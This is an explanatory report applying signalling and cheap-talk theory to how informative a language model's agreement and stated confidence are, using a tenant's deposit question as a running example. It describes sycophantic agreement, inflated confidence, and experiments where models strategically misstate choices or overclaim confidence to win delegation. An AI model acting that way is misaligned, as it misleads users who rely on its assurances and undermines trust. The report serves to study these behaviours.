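# When an AI Model's Agreement or Stated Certainty Carries Information: Cheap Talk, Costly Signals and Credible Assurances

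## Cheap talk, costly signals and what it means for an assurance to inform

People often tell a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude what they believe and ask whether it is true. Suppose a tenant types that her landlord has thirty days to return her deposit, and the assistant replies, "You're right, I'm certain." The reply contains two assurances. In this report, assurances are a model's expressions of agreement ("you're right") and certainty ("I'm sure") and its promises ("I will do X"). Deposit law varies by place, so her claim may be false. She could lose money if she relies on the reply, meaning she acts on it without looking up the rule herself. How much should the reply change her confidence in the claim?

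Most of the economic theory about this situation is older than language models. It describes a sender, who knows something and speaks, and a receiver, who hears the message and acts. Here the model is the sender and the tenant is the receiver.

### Free talk can inform, and costly acts can fail to

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, binds no one and cannot be verified. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, used this three-part description for firms talking before they enter a market, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) applies much the same one to language models. The assistant's reply fits it. The model can type "I'm certain" as easily when the claim is false as when it is true, the words commit neither the model nor its developer to anything, and the tenant has no way to inspect the certainty. (She can look up the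 law, of course, but then she no longer needs the assurance.)

When a man selling a used car says "It runs fine," that is cheap talk. A one-year warranty is a costly signal, meaning a message or act that costs more when what it conveys is false. The warranty costs him little if the car is sound and a lot if it isn't, so a buyer can learn something from his willingness to offer it.

An assurance can be informative even without a warranty. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a simple example. A company wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs, a demanding one that suits high ability or an undemanding one that suits low ability. Only Sally knows her ability. If it is high, she will enjoy the demanding job and find the other boring. If it is low, the demanding job will make her miserable. So she tells the company the truth, and the company believes her. She would face no penalty for lying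 itself, but the company acts on what she says, so a lie would put her in the wrong job.

A signal can be costly and still carry no information. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers two kinds of workers, one producing 1 for an employer and the other 2, whom the employer cannot tell apart at hiring. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, in money and effort. In one example, the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with the education, less than the 1 they would get without it, so they don't enroll. More productive workers net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do. The diploma separates the two groups perfectly, although education in this example doesn't raise anyone's output, and any threshold between 1 and 2 would have the same effect.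 If education cost both groups *y*/2, however, all the workers would enroll and the employer could not use the diploma to tell them apart.

Whether a message informs therefore depends on the difference in cost between a true message and a false one. Biologists argued about this for a long time, because the influential "handicap principle" held that animal signals are honest only if they are costly to honest senders. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) showed mathematically that an honest signal can cost its sender any amount, including nothing, so long as exaggerating would leave the sender worse off. This is encouraging for language models, because an arrangement could make false assurances costly without adding a cost to true ones.

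### Measuring what a message is worth

A message informs to the extent that the sender sends it more often when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. For agreement, it is the rate at which the assistant agrees with true claims divided by the rate at which it agrees with false ones. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

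In the tenant example, suppose claims like hers are true with probability 0.6, or odds of 1.5. Her assistant is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users beyond what the facts support. It agrees with 98% of true claims, but also with 60% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it agrees with 588 of the 600 true ones and 240 of the 400 false ones, so 71% of its 828 agreements are with true claims. Its firm "You're right" therefore raises the probability that the tenant's claim is true only from 0.60 to 0.71.

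An objection, however, lowers her probability that the claim is true to 0.07, because the assistant objects to only 12 of the true claims but 160 of the false ones. The table adds a stricter assistant that agrees with 10% of false claims.

| Message | Rate when the claim is true | Rate when it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic assistant agrees | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.71 |
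| Sycophantic assistant disagrees | 2% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Stricter assistant agrees | 98% | 10% | 9.8 | 0.94 |
| Stricter assistant disagrees | 2% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Both assistants agree with true claims equally often, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.94 comes entirely from how often they withhold agreement from false ones. The sycophantic assistant's agreement is also weak evidence because it is so common. Her probabilities after each message, weighted by how often that message arrives, must average to the 0.6 she started from. Since this assistant agrees 83% of the time, its agreement can raise her probability only a little, while its withholding agreement must lower it much more.

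So a message that goes against the speaker's known bias is the most informative. But the figure of 0.07 is this low only because the assistant seldom objects to true claims. If it objected to 10% of them out of ignorance, an objection would lower her probability only to 0.27.

Real counts show the same asymmetry. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on classifying definitions, with the question worded to invite agreement. Agreement was the right answer in 691 cases, and the model gave it in 663. It was the wrong answer in 646 cases, and the model gave it in 141. Agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, while a failure to agree was about 19 times as likely when agreement was wrong as when it was right. With a plain yes-or-no question, the corresponding ratios were roughly 7 for a yes and 10 for a no. No user voiced an opinion in these tests, so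 they measure the model's response to wording rather than flattery.

Newspaper endorsements offer a cleaner test of the lean itself, on human readers. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) models a newspaper that gets a noisy indication of which presidential candidate is better and endorses the Democrat if the indication clears a threshold *p*. The further right the newspaper leans, the higher the threshold. When it endorses the Democrat, readers who know *p* should revise their view of the candidate in proportion to φ(*p*)/(1 − Φ(*p*)), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. This ratio is 0.29 for a left-leaning newspaper with *p* = −1 and 1.53, about five times as much, for a right-leaning one with *p* = 1.

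Surveys of voters before and after endorsements in 2000 and 2004 supported the prediction. Brown University (2011) reported that *The New York Times*'s endorsement of Al Gore won over fewer than 1% of its readers. The *Denver Post*'s endorsement of Gore, which the researchers' statistical model had given a probability of only 35%, won over about 3%.

*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) went further. Following a 1985 model by Calvert, it argued that political leaders should value biased advisers, because an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a warning that a neutral adviser cannot. This is right about the unexpected recommendation, but the tenant would still do better with the stricter assistant, because both its agreement and its disagreement are more useful to her.

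All of this assumes that the receiver knows the sender's lean. A tenant who mistakes her sycophantic assistant for the strict one will end up 0.94 confident instead of 0.71 because she used the wrong ratio, even though her reasoning was otherwise correct. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) extends the point from bare agreement to evidence. If an assistant picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis and she treats them as a fair sample, correct updating makes her steadily more confident in it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models two users, one who believes the chatbot is impartial and one who allows that it might not be.

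A model's lean toward agreement is hard to know because it shifts with the phrasing of the question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Adding a statement like "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and raised it in 105 of the models. Parikh tested both options of every decision, so a model's own preference for one of them cannot explain the rise. These decisions have no correct answer, so the results do not yield a likelihood ratio, but they do show that a rate of agreement measured under one phrasing is a poor guide to the rate under another.

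The receiver also has to recognize the message. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers placed false statements inside requests for study resources or academic papers and sent them to seven models in five languages. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies. However, 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first, and an experiment with 300 people suggested that such ambiguous pushback may leave a misconception uncorrected. If the tenant mistakes half of her sycophantic assistant's objections for agreement, then apparent agreement is even weaker evidence (0.65 instead of 0.71), and she misses half of the most informative messages she gets.

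### Babbling, pooling, separating

So far, the rates of 98% and 60% have been assumptions. Game theorists derive such rates from what the sender and the receiver want. They look for an equilibrium, which is a way of talking and a way of responding such that neither side could do better by changing only its own part. The receiver's beliefs must also be correct, which for Spence meant that experience confirms them. An employer who believes that diplomas mark productive workers, and hires on that belief, is in equilibrium if the people he hires turn out as he expected.

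Senders pool when they all say the same thing despite being in different situations. An assistant that answered "you're right" to every claim would be pooling, and its answer would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If senders instead say different things in different situations, as Sally does when she reports her ability truthfully, they separate, and the receiver learns the facts. The tenant's assistant falls between pooling and separating.

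Babbling is an outcome in which messages do not depend on the facts and the receiver rightly ignores them. The messages may still vary, as they would if an assistant handed out praise and doubt at random, but the variation carries no information about the facts. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, notes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, so even Sally's game has one. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, the company earns 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If it ignores her and thinks both abilities equally likely, it expects 0.5 from the demanding job and 1.5 from the undemanding one, so it always offers the latter. Since nothing she says will change the offer, she has no reason to let her message depend on her ability, and the company is right to ignore a message that doesn't.

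Farrell and Rabin thought this outcome absurd for two parties who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argued that real listeners begin with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Sometimes the answer gives them reason to discount the claim. If the demanding job in the example paid better and Sally wanted it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability in either case, and her listener would learn nothing from it. Cases between these two depend on the interest gap, *b*, which is the distance between the action the sender would like and the action that is best for the receiver.

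### What training pays for

The tenant's question about motive seems odd when the speaker is a language model, which has no stake in her deposit. Its closest equivalent to an interest is whatever its training rewarded, and developers usually train a model in several stages that reward different things.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and adjusts it when the prediction is off. The model learns to write "you're right" where people writing similar text would have written it. Any connection between the phrase and the truth comes from those writers, who were sometimes well informed but at other times were just being polite.

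The next stage is approval training, also known as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Human raters compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. The developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate their choices, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like being told they are right, this training rewards agreement whether or not it is deserved. Reward models can have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that five reward models switched from favoring the correct answer to favoring a user's wrong suggestion in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

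Correctness-only reward is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which suits problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it stated. It can't increase its reward by flattering a rater, but a model that says "I'm certain" with every answer gets the same reward as it would if it said so only when it was right.

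### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant can also state its certainty as a number, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

A model that says "70%" after every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Someone who had never used the model could learn its overall accuracy from the number, but not whether a particular answer is more likely to be right than the others.

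Now take a second model that attaches "90%" to half of its 100 answers and "50%" to the other half. It is right on 45 of the first 50 and 25 of the second, so it also gets 70 right in total and it too is perfectly calibrated. Its numbers are useful because "90%" accompanies 45 of its 70 right answers and only 5 of its 30 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. The tenant could act on a "90%" answer and look up the law after a "50%" one.

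The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, plus half the probability of a tie. The model that always gives a score of 70% has an AUROC of 0.5, the level of chance, because every pair is a tie. The second model has an AUROC of 0.74.

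A third model might output "99%" where the second outputs "90%", and "95%" where the second outputs "50%". Its AUROC is still 0.74, because AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, but its calibration is very poor. A user with a record of its past answers could learn to read "95%" as a 50% chance. A new user who took "95%" at face value would rely on those answers and be wrong half the time.

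Training can directly reward a model for stating its confidence honestly by using a proper scoring rule, under which the model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. A reward based only on whether the answer is correct is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it gives the model no incentive to state it honestly.

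## How much free messages can convey when interests differ

Sally told the company the truth because a lie would have put her in the wrong job. But an assistant that gains a little when users trust it too much has interests close to theirs but not identical. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such cases, when messages are free, the sender can credibly report only a range that contains the truth.

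In the simplest version of their model, a state *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The sender sees *t* and sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses an action *a*. The receiver loses (*a* − *t*)², so she does best when her action matches the state. The sender loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so it does best when the action exceeds the state by *b*, the interest gap.

Let *t* be the chance that the assistant's answer to the tenant is right, and let *a* be how heavily she relies on it. When *t* is 0.60, her ideal *a* is also 0.60. If *b* is 0.12, the assistant's payoff is highest when *a* is 0.72. Both favor more reliance when *t* is higher, and they differ only on the amount. Because her loss is a squared error, her best choice of *a* after any message is the average of *t* over all the cases in which the assistant would send that message. The model generously assumes that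 the assistant knows *t* exactly and that the tenant knows *b*.

### From exact numbers to two messages

The assistant can't simply report *t*, however small the gap. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains why. If the receiver took the number at face value, the sender would get exactly the action it wants by adding its bias, so it would say "72%" when the truth was 60%. The lecturer compares this to an adviser who favors military intervention and tells the president that the conflict is really serious, instead of saying that he is an interventionist.

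The tenant could learn to subtract 12 points, but then the assistant would do best to add 24, and she would have to subtract 24. Percentages also can't go above 100, so even in the first round of inflation, the assistant would claim "100%" for every answer with a chance of 88% or more.

A cruder vocabulary works better. Suppose the assistant says "I'm fairly sure" when *t* is above some cut *c* and "I'm not sure" when it is below. After "not sure", the tenant knows only that *t* lies between 0 and *c*, so her best action is *c*/2. After "fairly sure", it is (1 + *c*)/2. For neither message to tempt the assistant into lying, an assistant whose *t* is exactly *c* must be indifferent between them. It would like an action of *c* + *b*, so this must lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

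*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = 1/4 + *c*/2

Solving for the cut gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*. With *b* = 0.12 the cut is at 0.26, so "not sure" covers the range from 0 to 0.26 and "fairly sure" the range from 0.26 to 1. The tenant responds with 0.13 or 0.63.

An assistant whose answer has a 20% chance of being right now has no reason to exaggerate. It would like her to act on 0.32, slightly more than the answer warrants. The honest message leads her to act on 0.13, which is 0.19 lower than the assistant wants, but the only dishonest message available leads her to act on 0.63, which is 0.31 higher. With a 30% answer, the assistant would like her to act on 0.42. That is closer to 0.63 than to 0.13, so it prefers to say "fairly sure", which is also the honest message for that answer.

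Before the message, the tenant would put the chance that the answer is right at 0.50. "Fairly sure" raises it to 0.63, a likelihood ratio of 1.7, and "not sure" lowers it to 0.13, a ratio of 0.15. As with the sycophantic assistant, the reassuring message is weaker evidence because it is so common, here making up 74% of all messages.

The cut moves down as the gap grows, and reaches zero when *b* is 1/4. At that point, even an assistant that knows its answer is worthless would like the tenant to act on 0.25, which is as close to 0.50 as it is to 0. With any larger gap, it would claim to be fairly sure, just like an assistant with a perfect answer, and the tenant would learn nothing. A disagreement of 25 percentage points about how much to rely on an answer is enough to make free talk useless, even though the two parties agree on which answers deserve more reliance.

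### More messages, or none

Smaller gaps allow more messages. A cell is a range of *t* that shares a message, and the receiver's action for each cell is its midpoint. A sender on the boundary between two cells is indifferent between their messages only if the point halfway between the two midpoints is *b* above the boundary. That point is above the boundary by a quarter of the difference between the cells' lengths, so each cell must be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

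The lengths of the *N* cells must add up to 1, so the first cell has length (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1))/*N*. This length must be positive, so *N*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1/(2*b*). The largest whole number *N* that satisfies this is −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up.

With *b* = 0.04, 1/(2*b*) is 12.5. Four cells fit, because 4 × 3 = 12 is below that limit, but five do not, because 5 × 4 = 20 is above it. The boundaries are at 0, 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 and 1. A gap of four percentage points therefore reduces a continuous scale to four grades, and the assistant would use the lowest for only 1% of its answers. The top grade is the widest, so the tenant gets the same message for an answer that is barely better than a coin flip as for one that is certain to be right. Ten grades would require a gap below 0.006.

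Crawford and Sobel found that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions. Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

The vagueness hurts the sender as well. With *b* = 0.12 and two messages, the tenant's average loss is 0.035, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing and zero if she learns *t* exactly. The assistant's average loss is always *b*², or 0.014, higher than hers, so it loses 0.050 in the two-message equilibrium but would lose only 0.014 if it were always honest and she believed it. Before seeing *t*, it would therefore prefer to commit to honesty. A promise can't commit it, because the promise would be cheap talk too, and once it has seen *t* it would prefer to inflate it.

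When *b* = 0.04, the assistant's messages can distinguish at most four grades. There are also equilibria with three, two and one. The one-message equilibrium is called babbling, and in it the tenant acts on 0.50 whatever she hears. The assistant can't change this by using an unusual phrase because, as the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture points out, she can respond to an unexpected message just as she does to the others. Her average loss is 0.083 under babbling, compared with 0.013 with four grades. The assistant also does worse, but neither can improve the outcome alone. The size of the gap between their interests therefore limits how much free talk can convey, but doesn't guarantee that it conveys anything. Farrell and Rabin object to babbling because of how people ordinarily listen, but the mathematics does not rule it out.

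### A sender that always wants reliance

Crawford and Sobel's sender wants only somewhat more reliance than the facts support, so a big exaggeration can backfire. An assistant might instead prefer that the tenant rely on its answer whatever the facts, while she chooses between relying on it and looking up the law. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2017) analyzes senders of this kind, whose preferences are known and do not depend on the facts, such as salespeople who earn higher commissions on some products and job candidates who want to get hired.

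Suppose the tenant thinks the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and will rely on it only if that chance is at least 0.8. If a message could persuade her to rely on the answer, the assistant would send it whether or not the answer was right. She would therefore learn nothing from the message, stay at 0.6, and look up the law. If she started at 0.9 instead, no message would stop her from relying on the answer, because the assistant would never send one that did. In both cases, "I'm certain" has no effect on what she does.

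The assistant can still convey a little information in this setting, provided that it doesn't change the tenant's decision. If she starts out 90% sure that an answer is right, the assistant might honestly distinguish answers that are 85% likely to be right from those that are 95% likely, since she relies on both. Lipnowski and Ravid show that information can pass in almost every case with two actions, but that the sender can never benefit from it. The information doesn't help the tenant either, because she only has to decide whether to look up the law.

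Adding a third option changes what free messages can convey. In the paper's main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. Exactly one reform is good, and initially each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker gains 1 from a good reform and loses 3 from a bad one, so he needs to be at least 75% sure a reform is good before he passes it. The think tank gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and nothing from the status quo, regardless of which reform is good.

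The think tank can still inform the lawmaker. It always recommends reform 2 when that is the good one, and also recommends it a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is therefore right 75% of the time, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent, and he follows it half the time. A recommendation of reform 1 is always right, and he always follows it. The think tank gets an average of 1 from either recommendation, so it has nothing to gain by switching. It is willing to recommend reform 1 only because the lawmaker is skeptical when it recommends reform 2, which he knows it prefers.

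The lawmaker's skepticism hurts the think tank. If the think tank could commit to the same pattern of recommendations, the lawmaker could always follow either recommendation, and the think tank's average payoff would rise from 1 to 5/3.

### Why comparisons can survive

An assistant with more than one answer to promote can also say something credible. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) showed that a sender who knows about at least two things can always make a believable comparison between them, provided the sender's preferences are known and do not depend on the facts. The comparison is believable because it raises the listener's estimate of one thing while lowering the estimate of another. A sender who knows about only one quantity, and always wants the estimate of it to be higher, has no such option because it would always choose the message that produced the higher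 estimate.

Suppose the tenant also asks whether the landlord owes her interest on the deposit. Each answer's chance of being right is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the assistant's objective is to maximize her total reliance on the two answers. If it says, "I'm surer about the deadline than about the interest," she raises her estimate of the chance that the deadline answer is right from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the other to 1/3. The opposite claim would swap the two estimates, but they would still add up to 1. The assistant therefore gains nothing by lying, and she learns which answer to check first. If she believed "I'm sure about both," the total would rise, so the assistant would say it whether or not it was true, and she should ignore it.

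A free message can benefit the sender as well as the receiver. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a salesperson with two products and a customer who may buy neither. The quality of each product and the value to the customer of buying nothing are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the salesperson says nothing, the customer expects a quality of 1/2 from each product and buys with probability 1/2. If the salesperson says which product is better, the customer expects a quality of 2/3 from that one and buys with probability 2/3.

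The result still holds when the speaker cares more about one issue than another, as long as the listener knows this. For example, a news network might want its audience to take two political scandals seriously but care four times as much about the first. If it plays up the first scandal, the audience must discount heavily, so any rise in how serious that scandal seems comes with a fall four times as large for the second. Playing up the second scandal, which the network has less reason to do, changes the audience's views much more.

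Chakraborty and Harbaugh also show that if the sender cares about a weighted total, a series of increasingly detailed comparisons can reveal almost everything except that total. So an assistant that gave 20 answers and wanted the user to rely on them as much as possible could credibly convey how they differ in reliability, but not how reliable they are as a group. Its free statements of confidence could therefore have discrimination without calibration, and the user would know which answers to check first but not how many to check.

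This requires her to know the assistant's bias. If training had rewarded it more for being believed about law than about arithmetic, and she didn't realize this, she would misread the comparison. Some uncertainty about the bias is tolerable. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that comparisons from a salesperson who might secretly favor either of two companies can still be informative if the salesperson knows about at least three products. They also point out that disclosing a speaker's bias can make communication worse when there is only one thing to talk about.

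### Eight models in Crawford and Sobel's game

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt gave a model the state to six decimal places, the payoffs and the gap *b* (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12), and asked for one short message to the receiver. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

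The researchers fixed this design in advance for 12,000 messages from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. These and some further tests brought the total to 39,569 messages.

A statistical procedure called the decoder took the receiver's role. It used part of the data to learn how a model's messages related to the true states, then estimated the states behind the remaining messages. The researchers measured how much these estimates revealed about the states, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The table compares the results with those in the most informative equilibrium. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its replies.

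| Interest gap *b* | Most cells possible | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed less as the gap grew, as the theory predicts, but at *b* = 0.12 they still conveyed about 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. It made almost no difference whether they were told to maximize their payoff or to be honest. People in laboratory versions of the game also convey less as the gap grows, but more than the equilibrium allows, according to the experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review.

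The models did this by stating the true number plus the bias. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they gave were within 0.002 of *t* + *b*. This is the inflation that the MIT lecturer expects from a sender whose listener takes numbers at face value.

So the messages were informative even though they were false. Suppose a model always adds 0.12 to the true state, so it reports 0.62 when the state is 0.50. A reader who knows this can subtract the 0.12 and recover 0.50 exactly. She then loses nothing, while the sender, whose payoff is highest when she acts on 0.62, loses *b*². A reader who doesn't know about the offset acts on 0.62, which is the best outcome for the sender.

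The decoder could undo the offset because it had a record of messages alongside the true states. The tenant has no such record and doesn't know *b*. If she knew only that her assistant's inflation was between 0 and 12 points, a claim of "62%" could mean anything from 50% to 62%. If the inflation changed from one question to the next, a record of past answers would let her correct for the average but not the variation. The benchmark's figure of 0.82 is therefore an estimate of what a well-informed reader could extract, and a new user would extract less.

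The models might have failed to play the equilibrium because they couldn't work it out. To check this, the researchers told them how many cells the most informative equilibrium had, but not the boundaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct cell in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the gap, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without extended reasoning never did.

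This doesn't prove that the successful models derived the boundaries, since the formula is standard and very likely appears in their training data. In a control test, the researchers instructed each model to use more cells than any equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction in 9% to 35% of its messages and stated a cell from the true equilibrium instead. The other models did so in at most 2% of theirs. Only Gemini therefore showed evidence of doing more than fitting cells to the number in the prompt.

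The hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and gap, because the decoder differs from the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's game. That receiver distrusts an exact number because she knows the sender would inflate it. The decoder fits whatever pattern it finds in the messages, regardless of the sender's motives, and the fitting removes any constant inflation. Against such a receiver, a sender with *b* = 0.12 loses 0.014 if it reveals the state and 0.050 if it uses only two vague messages.

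Revealing the state was thus the models' best policy as well as the more informative one. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues write, "nothing here shows what these models would do where vagueness pays."

The researchers also report an error that nearly reversed their findings about the hint. Their original decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. That worked while the messages were bare numbers. After the hint, some messages read "Interval 7" and others "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", so the decoder put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At *b* = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-cell partition in 80% of its messages, but the decoder recovered only two cells and gave an information score of 0.17. A corrected decoder, which handled each type of message separately, recovered six cells and gave a score of 0.54, close to the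 theoretical 0.53. They also checked the stated intervals directly against the theory, without any fitting, and the percentages for correct cells above come from that check.

### A game in which a false message can pay

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, come closer to testing what models do when honesty can lose them points. They gave 18 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, a version of the game Matching Pennies. The model secretly chose A or B and then sent a free message to another player, who also chose A or B. The model earned 20 points if the choices matched, and the other player earned 20 if they differed. Taylor and Bergen instructed the model to earn as many points as possible and didn't mention deception in the prompt.

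A model that has chosen A benefits if the other player believes it chose B, because the other player will then pick A to avoid a match. Taylor and Bergen ran 144 trials of each model in each condition and counted how often the message misstated the choice. They compared this with two games in which a lie could achieve nothing, one where every payoff was zero and one where the other player had chosen before the message arrived.

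Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in the zero-payoff game. Eleven also did so significantly more often when the message could still influence the other player than when it came too late. These comparisons are more informative than the raw rates, because a weak model may contradict itself out of confusion, but confusion alone wouldn't make it do so more often when it had an incentive to mislead. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the effect of the payoffs remained significant in only four models.

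Models with extended reasoning tended to misstate more. Qwen 3 30B and Mistral Small both have reasoning counterparts, and in each pair the reasoning version deceived substantially more often in Matching Pennies. But developers train reasoning models differently in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself is responsible. A reminder that "lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced deception in eight of the 18 models. With the reminder, GPT-4 Turbo stopped deceiving entirely, but Llama 3 70B still deceived at a fairly high rate.

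The highest rates of misstatement were around 50%, which is the least informative rate for the other player. If a model misstated its choice 10% of the time, whichever option it had chosen, "I chose A" would have a likelihood ratio of 9. At 50% the ratio is 1, and the message is babbling. At 100% the message would be perfectly informative, because the other player could reverse it, much as a reader can subtract a constant 0.12. Taylor and Bergen note that an ideally rational player would lie half the time against an equally rational opponent, but they say that much stronger evidence would be needed to conclude that the models reason this way.

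The two experiments are compatible because they give the sender different incentives. In Crawford and Sobel's game with *b* = 0.12, the sender and receiver want nearly the same thing, though the sender would benefit if the receiver believed a slightly inflated number. In Matching Pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the sender gains nothing by telling the truth. An assistant answering a tenant's question is probably closer to the first situation.

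Its exact position is hard to determine from these results, because in both experiments the prompt gave the model its interest, either as a value of *b* or as an instruction to collect points. The tenant's prompt contains neither, so any gap between her interests and the assistant's must come from elsewhere, chiefly its training.

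## Training rewards as the speaker's interests

The assistant is no longer earning rewards for its answers when the tenant asks about her deposit. It has nothing to gain if she relies on its reply, or to lose if the reply costs her money. Its interest gap *b* must therefore describe a lasting effect of training on the model, which can be understood in more than one way.

### A player or a rule

On one reading, training gave the model something like goals, and the model chooses its words for their likely effects, as a player in a game would. The misstatements in Matching Pennies fit this reading, since they were more common when the other player could still react to them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides further support. Its experiment gave a language model its true chance of success on each task, and a fee in the game whenever the user delegated the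 task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail according to the figure in its prompt. Ignorance can't explain this, because the model had the correct figure.

One can also treat the model as a fixed rule for turning situations into words, which training selected because its outputs scored well. The eight models in Crawford and Sobel's game seem to fit this description better. They added their bias to the true number even when told to be honest, although doing so gained them nothing. Even the model in the Confidence Game only partly behaved like a strategic player. It changed its reports when the immediate fee mattered more. Theory predicts this for an agent with a fragile reputation, but the model did the same when its reputation was secure.

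These experiments can't settle the matter, because a model that had merely learned to follow instructions would also pursue the payoffs in its prompt.

The tenant can assess an assurance without settling whether the speaker intends anything by it. A likelihood ratio needs only two rates, how often a signal appears when a claim is true and how often it appears when the claim is false, and these can be measured for a thermometer as well as for a person. The philosopher David Lewis showed in *Convention* (1969) how signals with no prior meaning can acquire one when a sender and a receiver develop matching habits. Brian Skyrms later argued that evolution or simple trial and error can produce such habits in creatures with no intentions. These signals can also mislead. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond, and the flash deceives the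 males whether or not the female intends it to.

So the sycophantic assistant's "You're right" has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 whether we treat the model as a rule or as a player. The choice matters when someone wants to apply previously measured rates to new answers. If the model is a rule, rates from a fair sample of questions should hold for similar questions. A player, however, might give careful assurances during a test and careless ones when it had something to gain from them.

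Asking the model what it believes is only a partial remedy. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) distinguishes a model's reported belief in an answer from its commitment, which is how firmly it would defend the answer if challenged. A model can argue convincingly for a misleading claim and yet report, when asked separately, that it thinks the claim is unlikely to be true. The tenant sees only the model's commitment unless she also asks what it believes.

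### Paying for a lie in training

An assistant loses nothing during use when it falsely says "I'm certain", but the developer can deduct points for this in training so that false assurances become rarer. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) provides the closest theory. It adds to Crawford and Sobel's game a penalty for the sender that grows with the distance between its claim and the truth.

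Let *m* be the assistant's claimed chance of being right and *t* the true chance. The assistant's loss is now (*a* − *t* − *b*)² + *k*(*m* − *t*)², where *a* is again the tenant's reliance and *k* is the weight on the penalty for lying. When *k* is zero, the assistant's claim is cheap talk.

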